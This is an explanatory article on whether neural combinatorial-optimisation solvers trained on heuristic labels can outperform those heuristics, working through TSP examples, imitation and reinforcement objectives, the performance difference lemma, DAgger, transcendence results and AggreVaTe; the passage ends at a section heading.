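# Can learned solvers surpass the heuristics that labelled their training data?

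## Heuristics, labels and what it means to surpass a teacher

Combinatorial optimisation means finding the best option in a finite but usually enormous set, for example the shortest delivery round, the tightest factory schedule or the largest group of meetings that can run without a clash. Operations researchers have written algorithms for such problems since the 1950s. Learned solvers are more recent. They are neural networks that take a problem as input and produce a solution, after training on many problems of the same kind. They are attractive when similar problems recur, because a network could exploit what stays the same. Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a trucking company that routes its vehicles through the same city every day, with only small changes in the traffic.

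Many of these networks train on examples already solved by a teacher, usually a computer program. The teacher's solutions are the labels, and the network that learns to reproduce them is the student. Often the teacher is a heuristic, a fast method that gives good but imperfect answers. The training data then includes its mistakes, which raises the question of whether the student can surpass the teacher.

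### Three standard problems

Most experiments with learned solvers use one of three problems. In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), a traveller must visit every city once and return to the start by the shortest route. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between cities $i$ and $j$, a tour is an ordering $\pi$ of the $n$ cities, and its length is

$$c(\pi) = d(\pi_n,\pi_1) + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} d(\pi_i,\pi_{i+1}).$$

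Four houses stand on a straight road, at kilometres 0, 3, 5 and 11. Only three different round trips visit all four. Two of them, 0–3–5–11 and 0–3–11–5, are 22 km long, and the third, 0–5–3–11, is 26 km long.

Capacitated vehicle routing (CVRP) adds a depot and a fleet. Each customer has a demand and each vehicle has a limited capacity. The solver must serve every customer using routes that start and end at the depot, with the smallest possible total length. The third problem, maximum independent set (MIS), has no geometry. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them, and the solver must pick as many nodes as possible without picking two that share an edge. For example, if the nodes are meetings and the edges join meetings that clash, the solution is the largest set of meetings with no clashes.

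Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of any of these problems in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size). Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in November 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Researchers long relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in its number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The best TSP algorithms with a worst-case guarantee still take roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The question whether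 a graph with $n$ nodes has an independent set of a given size, however, translates into a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables grows only in proportion to $n$. The new algorithms therefore solve MIS in less than exponential time too, though still in far more than polynomial time.

### Heuristics and exact solvers

The simplest TSP heuristic is nearest neighbour, which always goes to the closest unvisited city. From the house at kilometre 3 it goes to 5, then back to 0 (5 km away, against 6 km to the house at 11), then to 11 and home, which gives the 26 km tour. Farthest insertion is less short-sighted. It starts with a small closed tour, then repeatedly picks the city farthest from the tour and inserts it where it adds the least distance.

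Other heuristics improve an existing tour. A 2-opt step removes two legs and reconnects the pieces the other way round if that makes the tour shorter. In the 26 km tour, it can replace the legs 5–0 and 11–3, together 13 km, with 5–11 and 0–3, together 9 km, which gives one of the 22 km tours. The Lin–Kernighan–Helsgaun program (LKH) extends this idea to longer chains of exchanges. It gives each city a short list of promising neighbours to keep the search manageable, as Zheng, Kun and colleagues (2022) describe in *Reinforced Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun Algorithms for the Traveling Salesman Problems*. Its successor, LKH-3, handles many variants of the TSP, including CVRP. KaMIS, the usual strong heuristic for independent sets, shrinks the graph with reduction rules before it searches.

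An exact solver also delivers a proof that no better solution exists. The standard one for the TSP is Concorde, which has solved all 110 instances of the TSPLIB benchmark, the largest with 85,900 cities, according to the University of Waterloo's *Concorde TSP Solver*. Concorde first solves an easier problem in which a traveller may use fractions of a road, as long as the fractions at every city add up to two. Every real tour satisfies that rule, so the optimum of the easier problem is a lower bound on the length of any tour. Concorde then raises the bound by adding more rules that all real tours obey. When new rules no longer raise the bound enough, it splits the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain road and tours that do not. The proof is complete when the bound equals the length of the best tour found.

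The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* shows how differently the two kinds of program spend their time. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote LKH, received the file in December 2024 and within an hour had a tour that takes 15,399,990 seconds to walk. The next day he merged 47 LKH tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds. That tour was optimal, but Concorde took until March 2025 to prove it, using about 44 years of processor time by the estimate in the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*.

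### The optimality gap and the price of a label

The usual measure of a solution's quality is the optimality gap, the percentage by which its cost $c$ exceeds the best cost $c^*$:

$$\text{gap} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - c^*}{c^*}.$$

The nearest-neighbour tour of the four houses has a gap of $100 \cdot (26-22)/22$, or about 18.2%. Helsgaun's first Korean tour had a gap of 0.09%, or less than four hours on a 178-day walk. For MIS, where a larger set is better, the numerator becomes $c^* - c$.

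For large instances, the optimum may be unknown. Researchers can then use a lower bound instead. For example, Concorde's bound guarantees that Helsgaun's tour in the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest tour. More often, researchers use the best solution found by any method in the comparison, as *Unsupervised Diffusion Solver for Combinatorial Optimization via Combinatorial Adjoint Matching* (2026) does. A gap of zero then means that a method matched the best solution found, which may not be optimal. If the reference is the teacher's own solution, a student that beats the teacher has a negative gap.

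Training sets are large, which pushes their makers towards heuristics. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) used Concorde to label 1,280,000 instances, which was practical because they had only 20 to 50 cities each. Exact labelling is still practical at a few hundred cities. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* includes a tour of 383 mountains that was solved to optimality in 0.88 seconds, and at that rate a million or so labels would take one machine about two weeks. A thousand labels for instances the size of the Korean bar tour would take some 44,000 years of processor time.

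So the makers of training data settle for labels that may not be optimal. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) lists the usual ways to get them: use a heuristic, stop the solver at a time limit, or accept any solution within a prescribed gap. It adds that the effect of the resulting noise on the student remains poorly understood. Heuristic labels are common even where exact ones would be feasible. *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) takes its labels from LKH-3 for 500-city tours and from KaMIS for independent sets. At 500 cities this may sacrifice little quality, since LKH often finds the optimum on instances with a few hundred cities, as *A Speed-Up for Helsgaun's TSP Heuristic by Relaxing the Positive Gain Criterion* (Ammann, Ostermann and colleagues, 2024) notes. A "heuristic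 label" can therefore be anything from a tour 18% too long to an optimal tour that has not been proved optimal, and how far the student can surpass its teacher depends on how close the labels are to optimal.

### How a network produces a solution

A constructive solver builds the solution one decision at a time. For the TSP it looks at the cities and the partial tour, gives every unvisited city a probability of coming next, picks one, and repeats. A mask sets the probability of visited cities to zero, so the result is always a valid tour. The probability of a whole tour is the product of the steps:

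$$p_\theta(\pi \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(\pi_t \mid s, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_{t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the instance and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Pointer Networks, an early learned TSP solver from 2015, worked this way.

A heatmap solver scores every possible part of the solution at once. With 500 cities there are 124,750 possible legs, of which a tour uses 500, and the network estimates how likely each leg is to be in the tour. A simple decoder then assembles a tour from the high scores. This is fast, but the separate scores can conflict. If half the labels for the four houses show one of the 22 km tours and half show the other, a well-trained network gives a score of one half to legs that cannot all appear in the same tour, and the decoder has to choose among them. Joshi and colleagues found that constructive solvers did better on instances larger than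 those in training, but were slower.

Either kind of network can run greedily, taking the most probable choice at each step in a single pass. It can also search at solving time, for example by sampling 128 tours and keeping the shortest. Joshi and colleagues kept their searches small because a long search can hide a network's weakness.

### Two training objectives

Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, adjusts $\theta$ so that the label becomes probable. For a constructive solver with labels $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy

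$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,\pi^*)} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(\pi^*_t \mid s, \pi^*_1, \ldots, \pi^*_{t-1}).$$

For a heatmap solver, the same kind of penalty applies to each leg's yes-or-no score, and it does not include the tour length $c$.

Reward-driven learning, or reinforcement learning, dispenses with the label and minimises the expected cost of the student's own solutions:

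$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,c(\pi)\,].$$

This objective is harder to optimise. A tour is a discrete object, and nobody can nudge it a little and watch its length change smoothly. What does change smoothly is the probability of each tour. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient for an instance is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[(c(\pi) - b(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\pi \mid s)\big].$$

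This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Bello and colleagues applied to the TSP in 2016. The student samples tours, measures them, and makes those shorter than the baseline $b(s)$ more probable and longer ones less probable. The baseline, often the length of a typical tour on that instance, makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average.

The four houses show how the two objectives can conflict. Suppose that nearest neighbour, starting at kilometre 3, supplied the label. Two students have each driven to kilometre 5 and must choose between the houses at 0 and 11. The label is the house at 0, which leads to a total of 26 km, while going to 11 leads to 22 km.

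| Probability of driving to 0 | Probability of driving to 11 | Cross-entropy at this step | Expected tour length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 25.6 km |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 22.4 km |

The first student scores far better under imitation, while the second scores better under reward-driven learning. Better labels do not completely remove this mismatch. If the label is one of the two 22 km tours, cross-entropy still penalises a student that produces the other, equally short tour.

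Reward-driven learning has its own weakness, which is that the model may rarely sample good tours. In the table, the first student samples the shorter tour only one time in ten, and good tours are far rarer with hundreds of cities. Joshi and colleagues trained on 12.8 million instances of 200 cities, for 500 hours on university hardware, and farthest insertion still beat all their models. That 2020 result covers one budget and one family of networks, so it doesn't limit what later work can achieve, but it does explain why researchers kept using labels.

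### The ceiling argument

Critics of imitation argue that a student cannot outperform its teacher. *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026) states that labels from hand-made heuristics introduce "an inherent performance ceiling", because models learn to mimic solutions that may be suboptimal and "cannot surpass this upper bound". In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) argue that without a true reward or some other correcting signal, imitation has no way to overcome the expert's limitations, and even perfect imitation may yield a poor policy.

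The reasoning is sound for an ideal student. Given unlimited data and a large enough network, cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the student makes each choice exactly as often as the teacher does in the same situation. A student that samples its choices from those probabilities produces solutions that are, on average, exactly as good as the teacher's. Cross-entropy penalizes departures from the teacher equally whether they save 4 km or add 4 km.

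But the formula shows only that imitation has no mechanism for seeking improvement. It doesn't show that the student cannot surpass the teacher, because real students are never ideal and need not sample their choices. Whether their departures from the teacher tend to help or hurt is a question for theory and experiment.

### Four tests of surpassing

Authors who report that a student has surpassed its teacher may mean any of four things:

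1. The greedy test: on new instances, the student's single greedy solution is better on average than the teacher's. No search is involved on the student's side, so the credit goes to the network.
2. The equal-time test: the student may search, and the teacher gets the same computing time. On the four-house road, a student that finds a 22 km tour beats nearest neighbour started at kilometre 3. With a moment more, however, nearest neighbour can start from each house in turn and keep the shortest result, which is also 22 km.
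3. The best-solver test: the student competes with the strongest solver available for the problem, whoever supplied the labels.
4. The speed test: the student matches the teacher's quality in less time. Solving time alone flatters the student here, because labelling and training also cost time, which pays off only over many instances.

If the teacher is an exact solver, a learned solver cannot pass the first three tests, because the teacher's tours are already the shortest possible. It can surpass the teacher only on speed.

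A student of a weak teacher can pass the first test easily and still have no chance of passing the third. *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (Min and Gomes, 2026) describes a network that outputs a complete tour in one pass, within milliseconds. It consistently improved on nearest-neighbour baselines on instances of 100, 200 and 500 cities. The network learned from a smooth stand-in for tour length instead of labels, so it had no teacher, but a student of nearest neighbour with the same results would pass the greedy test. That student could not pass the best-solver test, because Concorde can find the optimal tour at these sizes and a network can at best match it.

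Larger instances leave learned solvers more room to surpass heuristics. *Unsupervised Diffusion Solver for Combinatorial Optimization via Combinatorial Adjoint Matching* reports that its network, which also trained without labels, found larger independent sets than KaMIS on random graphs with 9,000 to 11,000 nodes.

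## What copying alone can and cannot achieve in theory

The ceiling argument rests on a short calculation. Call the instance together with the decisions made so far the state $x$. In state $x$ the teacher takes action $a$ with probability $q(a \mid x)$ and the student takes it with probability $p(a \mid x)$. With unlimited labels, the student's average cross-entropy in that state is

$$-\sum_a q(a \mid x)\log p(a \mid x) \;=\; -\sum_a q(a \mid x)\log q(a \mid x) \;+\; \sum_a q(a \mid x)\log\frac{q(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}.$$

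The first sum on the right does not depend on the student. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at $p = q$. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a student at this minimum samples its steps, it therefore produces every complete solution as often as the teacher does, and its average objective value equals the teacher's.

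The calculation assumes that the student samples its actions, can represent the teacher's probabilities and has unlimited labels. Real solvers break all three assumptions, so their choices differ from the teacher's in ways that can make their solutions better or worse.

### The performance difference lemma

Let $Q(x,a)$ be the teacher's cost-to-go, the expected final cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and leaving every later decision to the teacher. Let $J$ be a solver's average total cost over instances with $n$ decisions each. Now imagine a chain of hybrid solvers. Hybrid $t$ lets the student make the first $t$ decisions and the teacher make the rest, so hybrid 0 is the teacher and hybrid $n$ is the student. The difference between the two ends of the chain is the sum of the differences between neighbours:

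$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[J(\text{hybrid } t) - J(\text{hybrid } t-1)\big].$$

Two neighbouring hybrids differ only in who makes decision $t$. In both, the student has made the decisions before it and the teacher makes those after it. The difference in their costs is therefore a difference in the teacher's cost-to-go at that one decision:

$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim \text{student}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\,Q(x_t,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\,Q(x_t,a)\Big].$$

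This is the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford proved it for discounted rewards in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), and the chain of hybrids comes from the proof in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, by Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015). Each term is the change in cost from the student's departures from the teacher at one step. The student beats the teacher exactly when these terms sum to a negative number.

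On the four-house road, nearest neighbour starts at kilometre 3 and drives to 5. A student that does the same has a difference of zero at this step. From 5, the teacher would go to the house at 0 and have 24 km left to drive in total. If the student goes to 11 instead and then follows the teacher, it has 20 km left: 6 km to 11, 11 km to the last house and 3 km home. The difference at this step is −4 km. Only one house is then left, so the remaining differences are zero. The sum is therefore −4 km, which is the difference between the student's 22 km tour and the teacher's 26 km tour.

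Cross-entropy does not measure how much each departure from the teacher worsens the solution. It is also averaged over the states that the teacher reaches, because the labels come from those, while the lemma counts the states that the student reaches. After one departure, the two sets of states may be quite different.

### Compounding errors

The difference in states is the source of the best-known warning about imitation. A student that has strayed from the teacher's path may face situations that none of its labels cover, and there it is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the states on the teacher's path. Then

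$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + n^2\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the teacher is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The chance that the student departs from the teacher's path is then at most $n\varepsilon$, and after departing it can lose at most $n$, so its expected extra loss is at most $n^2\varepsilon$. With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, this bound allows an extra loss of 25 out of a possible 50, even though the student averages only half an error per run on the teacher's own path.

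Total error can actually grow with the square of the number of steps, as the bound allows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. One mistake makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it. For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, the paper's formula gives about 9.4 wrong outputs on average.

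Errors do less damage when the teacher can recover from them. Let $u$ be the largest increase in the teacher's cost-to-go that a single wrong action can cause. Each term of the performance difference lemma is then at most $u$ times the probability of a disagreement, and the sum is at most $un\varepsilon$. With $u = 2$, the 50-step student loses at most 1 instead of 25. But $\varepsilon$ in this bound is the error rate in the student's own states, which ordinary labels do not control. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the student runs, the teacher labels the states the student reached, and the student retrains on all the labels collected so far. A heuristic such as nearest neighbour suits this procedure because it can continue from any partial tour. DAgger still trains the student to agree with the teacher, so the student learns to recover from its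 own errors but not from the teacher's.

More recent theory is kinder to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied students trained with cross-entropy on $N$ complete demonstrations. If the teacher is deterministic and is one of the $|\Pi|$ solvers that the student could become, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

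where $R$ is the range of the total cost. The number of steps enters only through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R = n$, and the loss grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. This requires that $|\Pi|$ does not grow with $n$, which is plausible for a constructive solver because it uses the same network at every step. The proof avoids the extra factor by counting whole runs that contain a departure, instead of individual errors. In the experiments, on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the student's relative loss any worse.

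All these bounds limit how far the student falls short of the teacher, but none shows that it cannot do better, and Foster and colleagues state that their teacher need not be optimal. For a deterministic teacher, the argument about whole runs also limits the student's gain. The two solvers produce different solutions only in runs where the student departs from the teacher. If that happens in 5% of runs, their average costs can differ by at most 5% of $R$. A very faithful copy of a deterministic heuristic therefore cannot be much better than the heuristic, and a large gain requires frequent or well-placed departures.

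When a teacher chooses at random, a student can disagree with it often and still perform just as well. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, describe an optimal teacher that picks at random between two actions in every state. Both actions must be optimal, so a student that always takes the first is also optimal, even though it disagrees with the label half the time. The same happens when labels alternate between the two 22 km tours of the four houses.

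### Random and systematic errors

Greedy decoding, a common way to depart from a random teacher, replaces the teacher's mixture of actions with the most frequent one. Its effect depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. The table uses an instance with 50 independent decisions, each with one right action and a penalty of 1 for an error. It gives the average total penalty for four teachers and for their perfect copies, which have learned the teachers' probabilities exactly.

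| Teacher's behaviour | Teacher's cost | Copy, sampled | Copy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time at every decision | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Right 40% of the time; three wrong actions, 20% each | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Right 40% of the time; the same wrong action 60% of the time | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Deterministic: always right at 35 decisions, always wrong at 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The first teacher errs at random, and its most frequent action at every decision is the right one. The greedy copy always takes that action. In terms of the lemma, this lowers the cost by an average of 0.3 per decision, or 15 over the 50 decisions. The third teacher systematically prefers one wrong action. Its greedy copy always takes that wrong action, which adds 0.4 per decision and raises the total cost from 30 to 50.

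The second and third teachers are equally bad by any measure of solution quality, yet the greedy copy of one is perfect and the greedy copy of the other is always wrong. A teacher's optimality gap alone therefore cannot show whether a student will surpass it. That depends on whether the teacher's errors are spread out or concentrated. The deterministic teacher always chooses the same action in a given situation, so its errors cannot average out, and a perfect copy repeats all 15 of them, greedy or not.

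### The low-temperature theorem

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this observation into a theorem, which they then tested on chess. Their term "transcendence" means that a student earns a higher average reward than the best of the teachers that produced its labels. The theorem concerns sampling at a temperature $\tau$, a number that controls how strongly the student favours its most probable output. For an input $x$ with possible outputs $y$, the student's adjusted probabilities are

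$$p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(p(y \mid x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(p(y' \mid x)/\tau\big)}.$$

As $\tau$ falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the most probable output, which is greedy decoding. (Language models usually apply the temperature to the logarithms of the probabilities, but the limit is the same.)

The setting is idealised. There are $k$ teachers, all facing the same distribution of inputs, and for each input chance decides which of them supplies the label, with equal odds. Every possible input has some probability of occurring in training. The student has unlimited data and can represent any function. Two results follow:

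1. A student that samples from the probabilities it has learned never beats the best teacher. Those probabilities are the average of the teachers' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of the teachers' rewards, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.
2. The student beats the best teacher at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if its greedy version beats the best teacher.

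Under the second result, whether the copy improves on its teacher depends on whether the most frequent label is good enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is for a single teacher that behaves optimally except that, with probability $\rho$, it picks one of all possible outputs at random. The best output is then the most frequent one as long as $\rho$ is below 1. Suppose that $\rho = 0.9$ and there are ten actions, one of which is best. The teacher takes the best action 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time. Over 50 decisions it makes 40.5 mistakes on average, while its greedy copy makes none.

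Few heuristics make random errors. Nearest neighbour, for example, always picks the closest unvisited city, so when that choice is wrong, it repeats the mistake whenever the same situation arises. The proof for noisy teachers covers only the first two of the table's four rows.

The theorem also deals with a single output for each input, whereas a constructive solver makes a sequence of decisions. If the whole tour counts as the output, the theorem applies to the single most probable tour, which step-by-step greedy decoding may miss. The performance difference lemma gives the right condition for the step-by-step case. Write $a^*(x)$ for the teacher's most frequent action in state $x$. A perfect copy, decoded greedily, beats its teacher exactly when

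$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim \text{greedy copy}}\Big[Q\big(x_t, a^*(x_t)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\,Q(x_t,a)\Big] < 0.$$

For a greedy copy to surpass its teacher, the teacher's usual choice must be better than the teacher's average choice in the states that the copy reaches. The usual choice does not have to be optimal, since a greedy copy also surpasses a teacher that usually makes a mediocre choice and occasionally a terrible one.

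### Several teachers with different errors

A systematic error can become harmless when the labels come from several teachers that make different errors. Suppose two teachers are each right 40% of the time, like the third teacher in the table, but one always chooses action A when it is wrong and the other always chooses action B. Each teacher has a cost of 30, and a greedy copy of either one has a cost of 50. If each supplies half the labels, the right action appears in 40% of them and each wrong action in 30%, so a greedy copy of the mixture is always right. If both teachers choose A when they are wrong, the mixture has the same label frequencies as either teacher alone, and the copy's cost is again 50.

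Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for specialists. They divide the inputs into $k$ groups and assume that each teacher is optimal in its own group and chooses at random elsewhere. With five teachers, ten actions and one best action, the best action receives 28% of the labels on every input and each other action receives 8%. The low-temperature student in effect picks the most common label, so it is optimal in all five groups and beats every teacher as long as the test includes inputs from at least two groups.

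They also simulated deterministic teachers. Five teachers sorted points in a 100-dimensional space into ten classes, each using a distorted copy of the correct rule, and a student with a rule of the same form trained on 10,000 labels. The student surpassed the best teacher when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. So a single teacher's errors need not be random, as long as the teachers do not share them.

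Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested how much voting can improve on individual experts, using simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held independently chosen false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. However, Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions. Heuristics may also share errors, since two methods that both favour short legs can make the same mistake on the same map.

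There is another way to gain from several teachers, and it works even with plain sampling. It requires dropping the assumption that every teacher is equally likely to label every input. Suppose one heuristic has a gap of 0% on maps with clustered cities and 20% on maps with scattered cities, while a second heuristic has the reverse. On an even mixture of maps, each averages 10%. If chance decides who labels which map, a student that samples also averages 10%. If the better heuristic supplies 90% of the labels on each kind of map, the student averages 2%. Abreu and colleagues give the general condition for two teachers $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be teacher $a$'s expected reward on input $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the probability that a label for $x$ comes from $a$. A student that samples can beat both teachers only if

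$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

so each teacher must tend to label the inputs on which it is the better one. In this example the student surpasses both heuristics but not the procedure that assigned the labels. Whoever knew which heuristic suits which map could run the right one every time and get a gap of 0%.

### Students that cannot represent their teacher

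So far the student has learned the teacher's probabilities exactly, but in practice it must estimate them from few labels. Suppose a teacher with two options at each decision is right 70% of the time. If the student sees 11 labels for the same decision and takes the majority, it is right 92% of the time and makes about 3.9 mistakes on average over 50 decisions, instead of 15. With only one label, it can only repeat what the teacher happened to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that chess positions after about the fifteenth move hardly ever recur, and a random map of 500 cities never does. A learned solver can therefore average out errors only by treating similar states as alike.

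A student with limited capacity has to do this whether it helps or not. If it cannot distinguish the states in a group $G$, the cross-entropy minimum moves from the teacher's behaviour in each state to the average over the group,

$$p(a \mid G) = \sum_{x \in G} w(x)\,q(a \mid x),$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of the group's labels that come from state $x$. This is the same averaging as with several teachers, and it can turn a deterministic teacher into one that looks random.

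Suppose a deterministic teacher makes 50 decisions between left and right, going left 35 times and right 15 times. Suppose also that left is always correct, and that the teacher goes right only because of something irrelevant, such as the order in which the data file lists the cities. A student that cannot tell the 50 states apart learns to assign left a probability of 70%. Under greedy decoding it always goes left, so it makes no mistakes where the teacher makes 15. A larger network that also received the file order could learn the teacher's quirk and make the same 15 mistakes.

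In the other version, the teacher is always correct. It goes right 15 times out of 50 because of a distant city that the student's input leaves out. The student again sees the teacher go left 70% of the time and always goes left, so it makes 15 errors. If it instead chose left at random 70% of the time, it would err on 30% of the 35 left turns and 70% of the 15 right turns, for an average of 21 errors.

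So limited capacity helps when the detail that the student misses explains only the teacher's errors, and hurts when the detail determines which action is right. Which case applies cannot be determined from the labels, because in both versions the student sees the same proportions and has the same cross-entropy of 0.61 per decision. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) concludes more generally that a student that cannot match the teacher everywhere must make some mistakes, and has to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious. That goes beyond copying, as does LOLS, the algorithm of Chang and colleagues, which measures the loss that results from alternative actions.

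The usual measures of the mismatch also fail to show whether a student's departures from its teacher improve or worsen its performance. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that teachers often use richer representations than their students. It scores a student by the probability that it departs from the teacher at least once in a run, using the larger of the training and testing values. The mismatch is the lowest score any available student can achieve. The students in both versions above depart in every run, so they score equally badly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) bounds the distance between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole runs. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The other is proportional to the number of steps times the smallest distance any available student can achieve, and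 more labels do not reduce it.

Limited capacity can also cause errors to compound. In an example by Chang and colleagues, two opposite first actions look identical in the student's input, so the student can only choose at random. Half the time it ends up in a state that the teacher never visits. If all its training data comes from the teacher's path, it has learned nothing about what to do there, so a small defect in its input causes a large loss.

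Heatmap solvers have a built-in limit of this kind. Their cross-entropy is lowest when each leg's score equals the share of the teacher's tours that contain it, and these scores do not record which legs belong together. On the four-house road, the conflict between the two 22 km tours does no harm, because once the decoder picks one disputed leg, only one other leg can complete the tour. On larger maps, the decoder can combine legs from different tours into a tour that the teacher would never produce, and it may be shorter or longer than the teacher's.

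In theory, the prospects for a student that copies a heuristic differ between weak and strong teachers. The nearest-neighbour rule, which goes to the closest unvisited city, is easy for a network to represent, and its short-sightedness affects every map, so an accurate copy will reproduce most of its errors. LKH is harder to copy, and its results vary from run to run, which is why Helsgaun could get a better tour of the Korean bars by merging 47 of LKH's tours. A student is more likely to average out errors that vary in this way, but on maps of a few hundred cities LKH's tours are often already optimal, so there is little left to gain.

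## What theory allows when the learner can measure cost

A model trained to copy nearest neighbour repeats the heuristic's mistakes because its labels do not record how each choice affects the tour's length. In combinatorial optimisation, a solution is easy to measure even when the best one is hard to find. The length of a tour, for example, is the sum of its legs. A training program can therefore try a different next city, have a solver finish the tour, and compare the lengths.

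On the four-house road, nearest neighbour starts at kilometre 3. If it finishes the tour after each possible first move, the total is 26 km when the first stop is the house at 5, and 22 km when it is the house at 0 or 11. One-step improvement means always taking the action that gives the lowest total when the teacher finishes. The performance difference lemma adds up, over all decisions, the difference between the total after the chosen action and the total after the teacher's own action. None of these differences is positive, so the result cannot be worse on average than the teacher's. Applying this rule at solving time is a form of search, because it requires completing one tour for every candidate move. The algorithms in this section measure costs during training instead, so the trained network can run greedily.

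### AggreVaTe: the teacher finishes

Ross and Bagnell (2014) proposed AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), an extension of DAgger, in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. The student builds a solution up to a randomly chosen decision and tries an action there. The teacher makes the remaining decisions, and the algorithm records the cost. After many runs, the student retrains to prefer actions with a low recorded cost, and the cycle repeats with the new student.

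DAgger, by contrast, treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a car near a cliff. After the car goes over the edge, the expert driver just steers straight, which is very easy to imitate, so DAgger may settle on a student that drives off the cliff immediately. AggreVaTe also takes into account the cost of going over the edge.

The performance difference lemma shows when such a student surpasses its teacher. In every state the student reaches, compare actions by their cost when the teacher finishes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average amount by which the student's action costs more than the best action, and $g$ the average amount by which the teacher's own action does. Over $n$ decisions,

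$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) = n(\varepsilon - g).$$

The student beats the teacher exactly when its mistakes cost less than the teacher's. The term $g$ can be large for a short-sighted heuristic, but it is zero for an optimal teacher, which the student cannot beat. Ross and Bagnell's own theorem leaves out $g$ and guarantees only that, given enough training rounds, the student costs at most about $n\varepsilon$ more than the teacher.

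AggreVaTe scores an action by how well the teacher would do after it, which misleads a student that is less skilled than the teacher. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The teacher can drive the short road, so that road gets the lower recorded cost. Even if no policy the student could learn can stay on the short road, AggreVaTe still sends the student there, and the student eventually falls. AggreVaTe also needs more runs, since measuring one cost can take a whole run, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training by imitation first and then refining the result with measured costs.

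### LOLS: the teacher and the student take turns finishing

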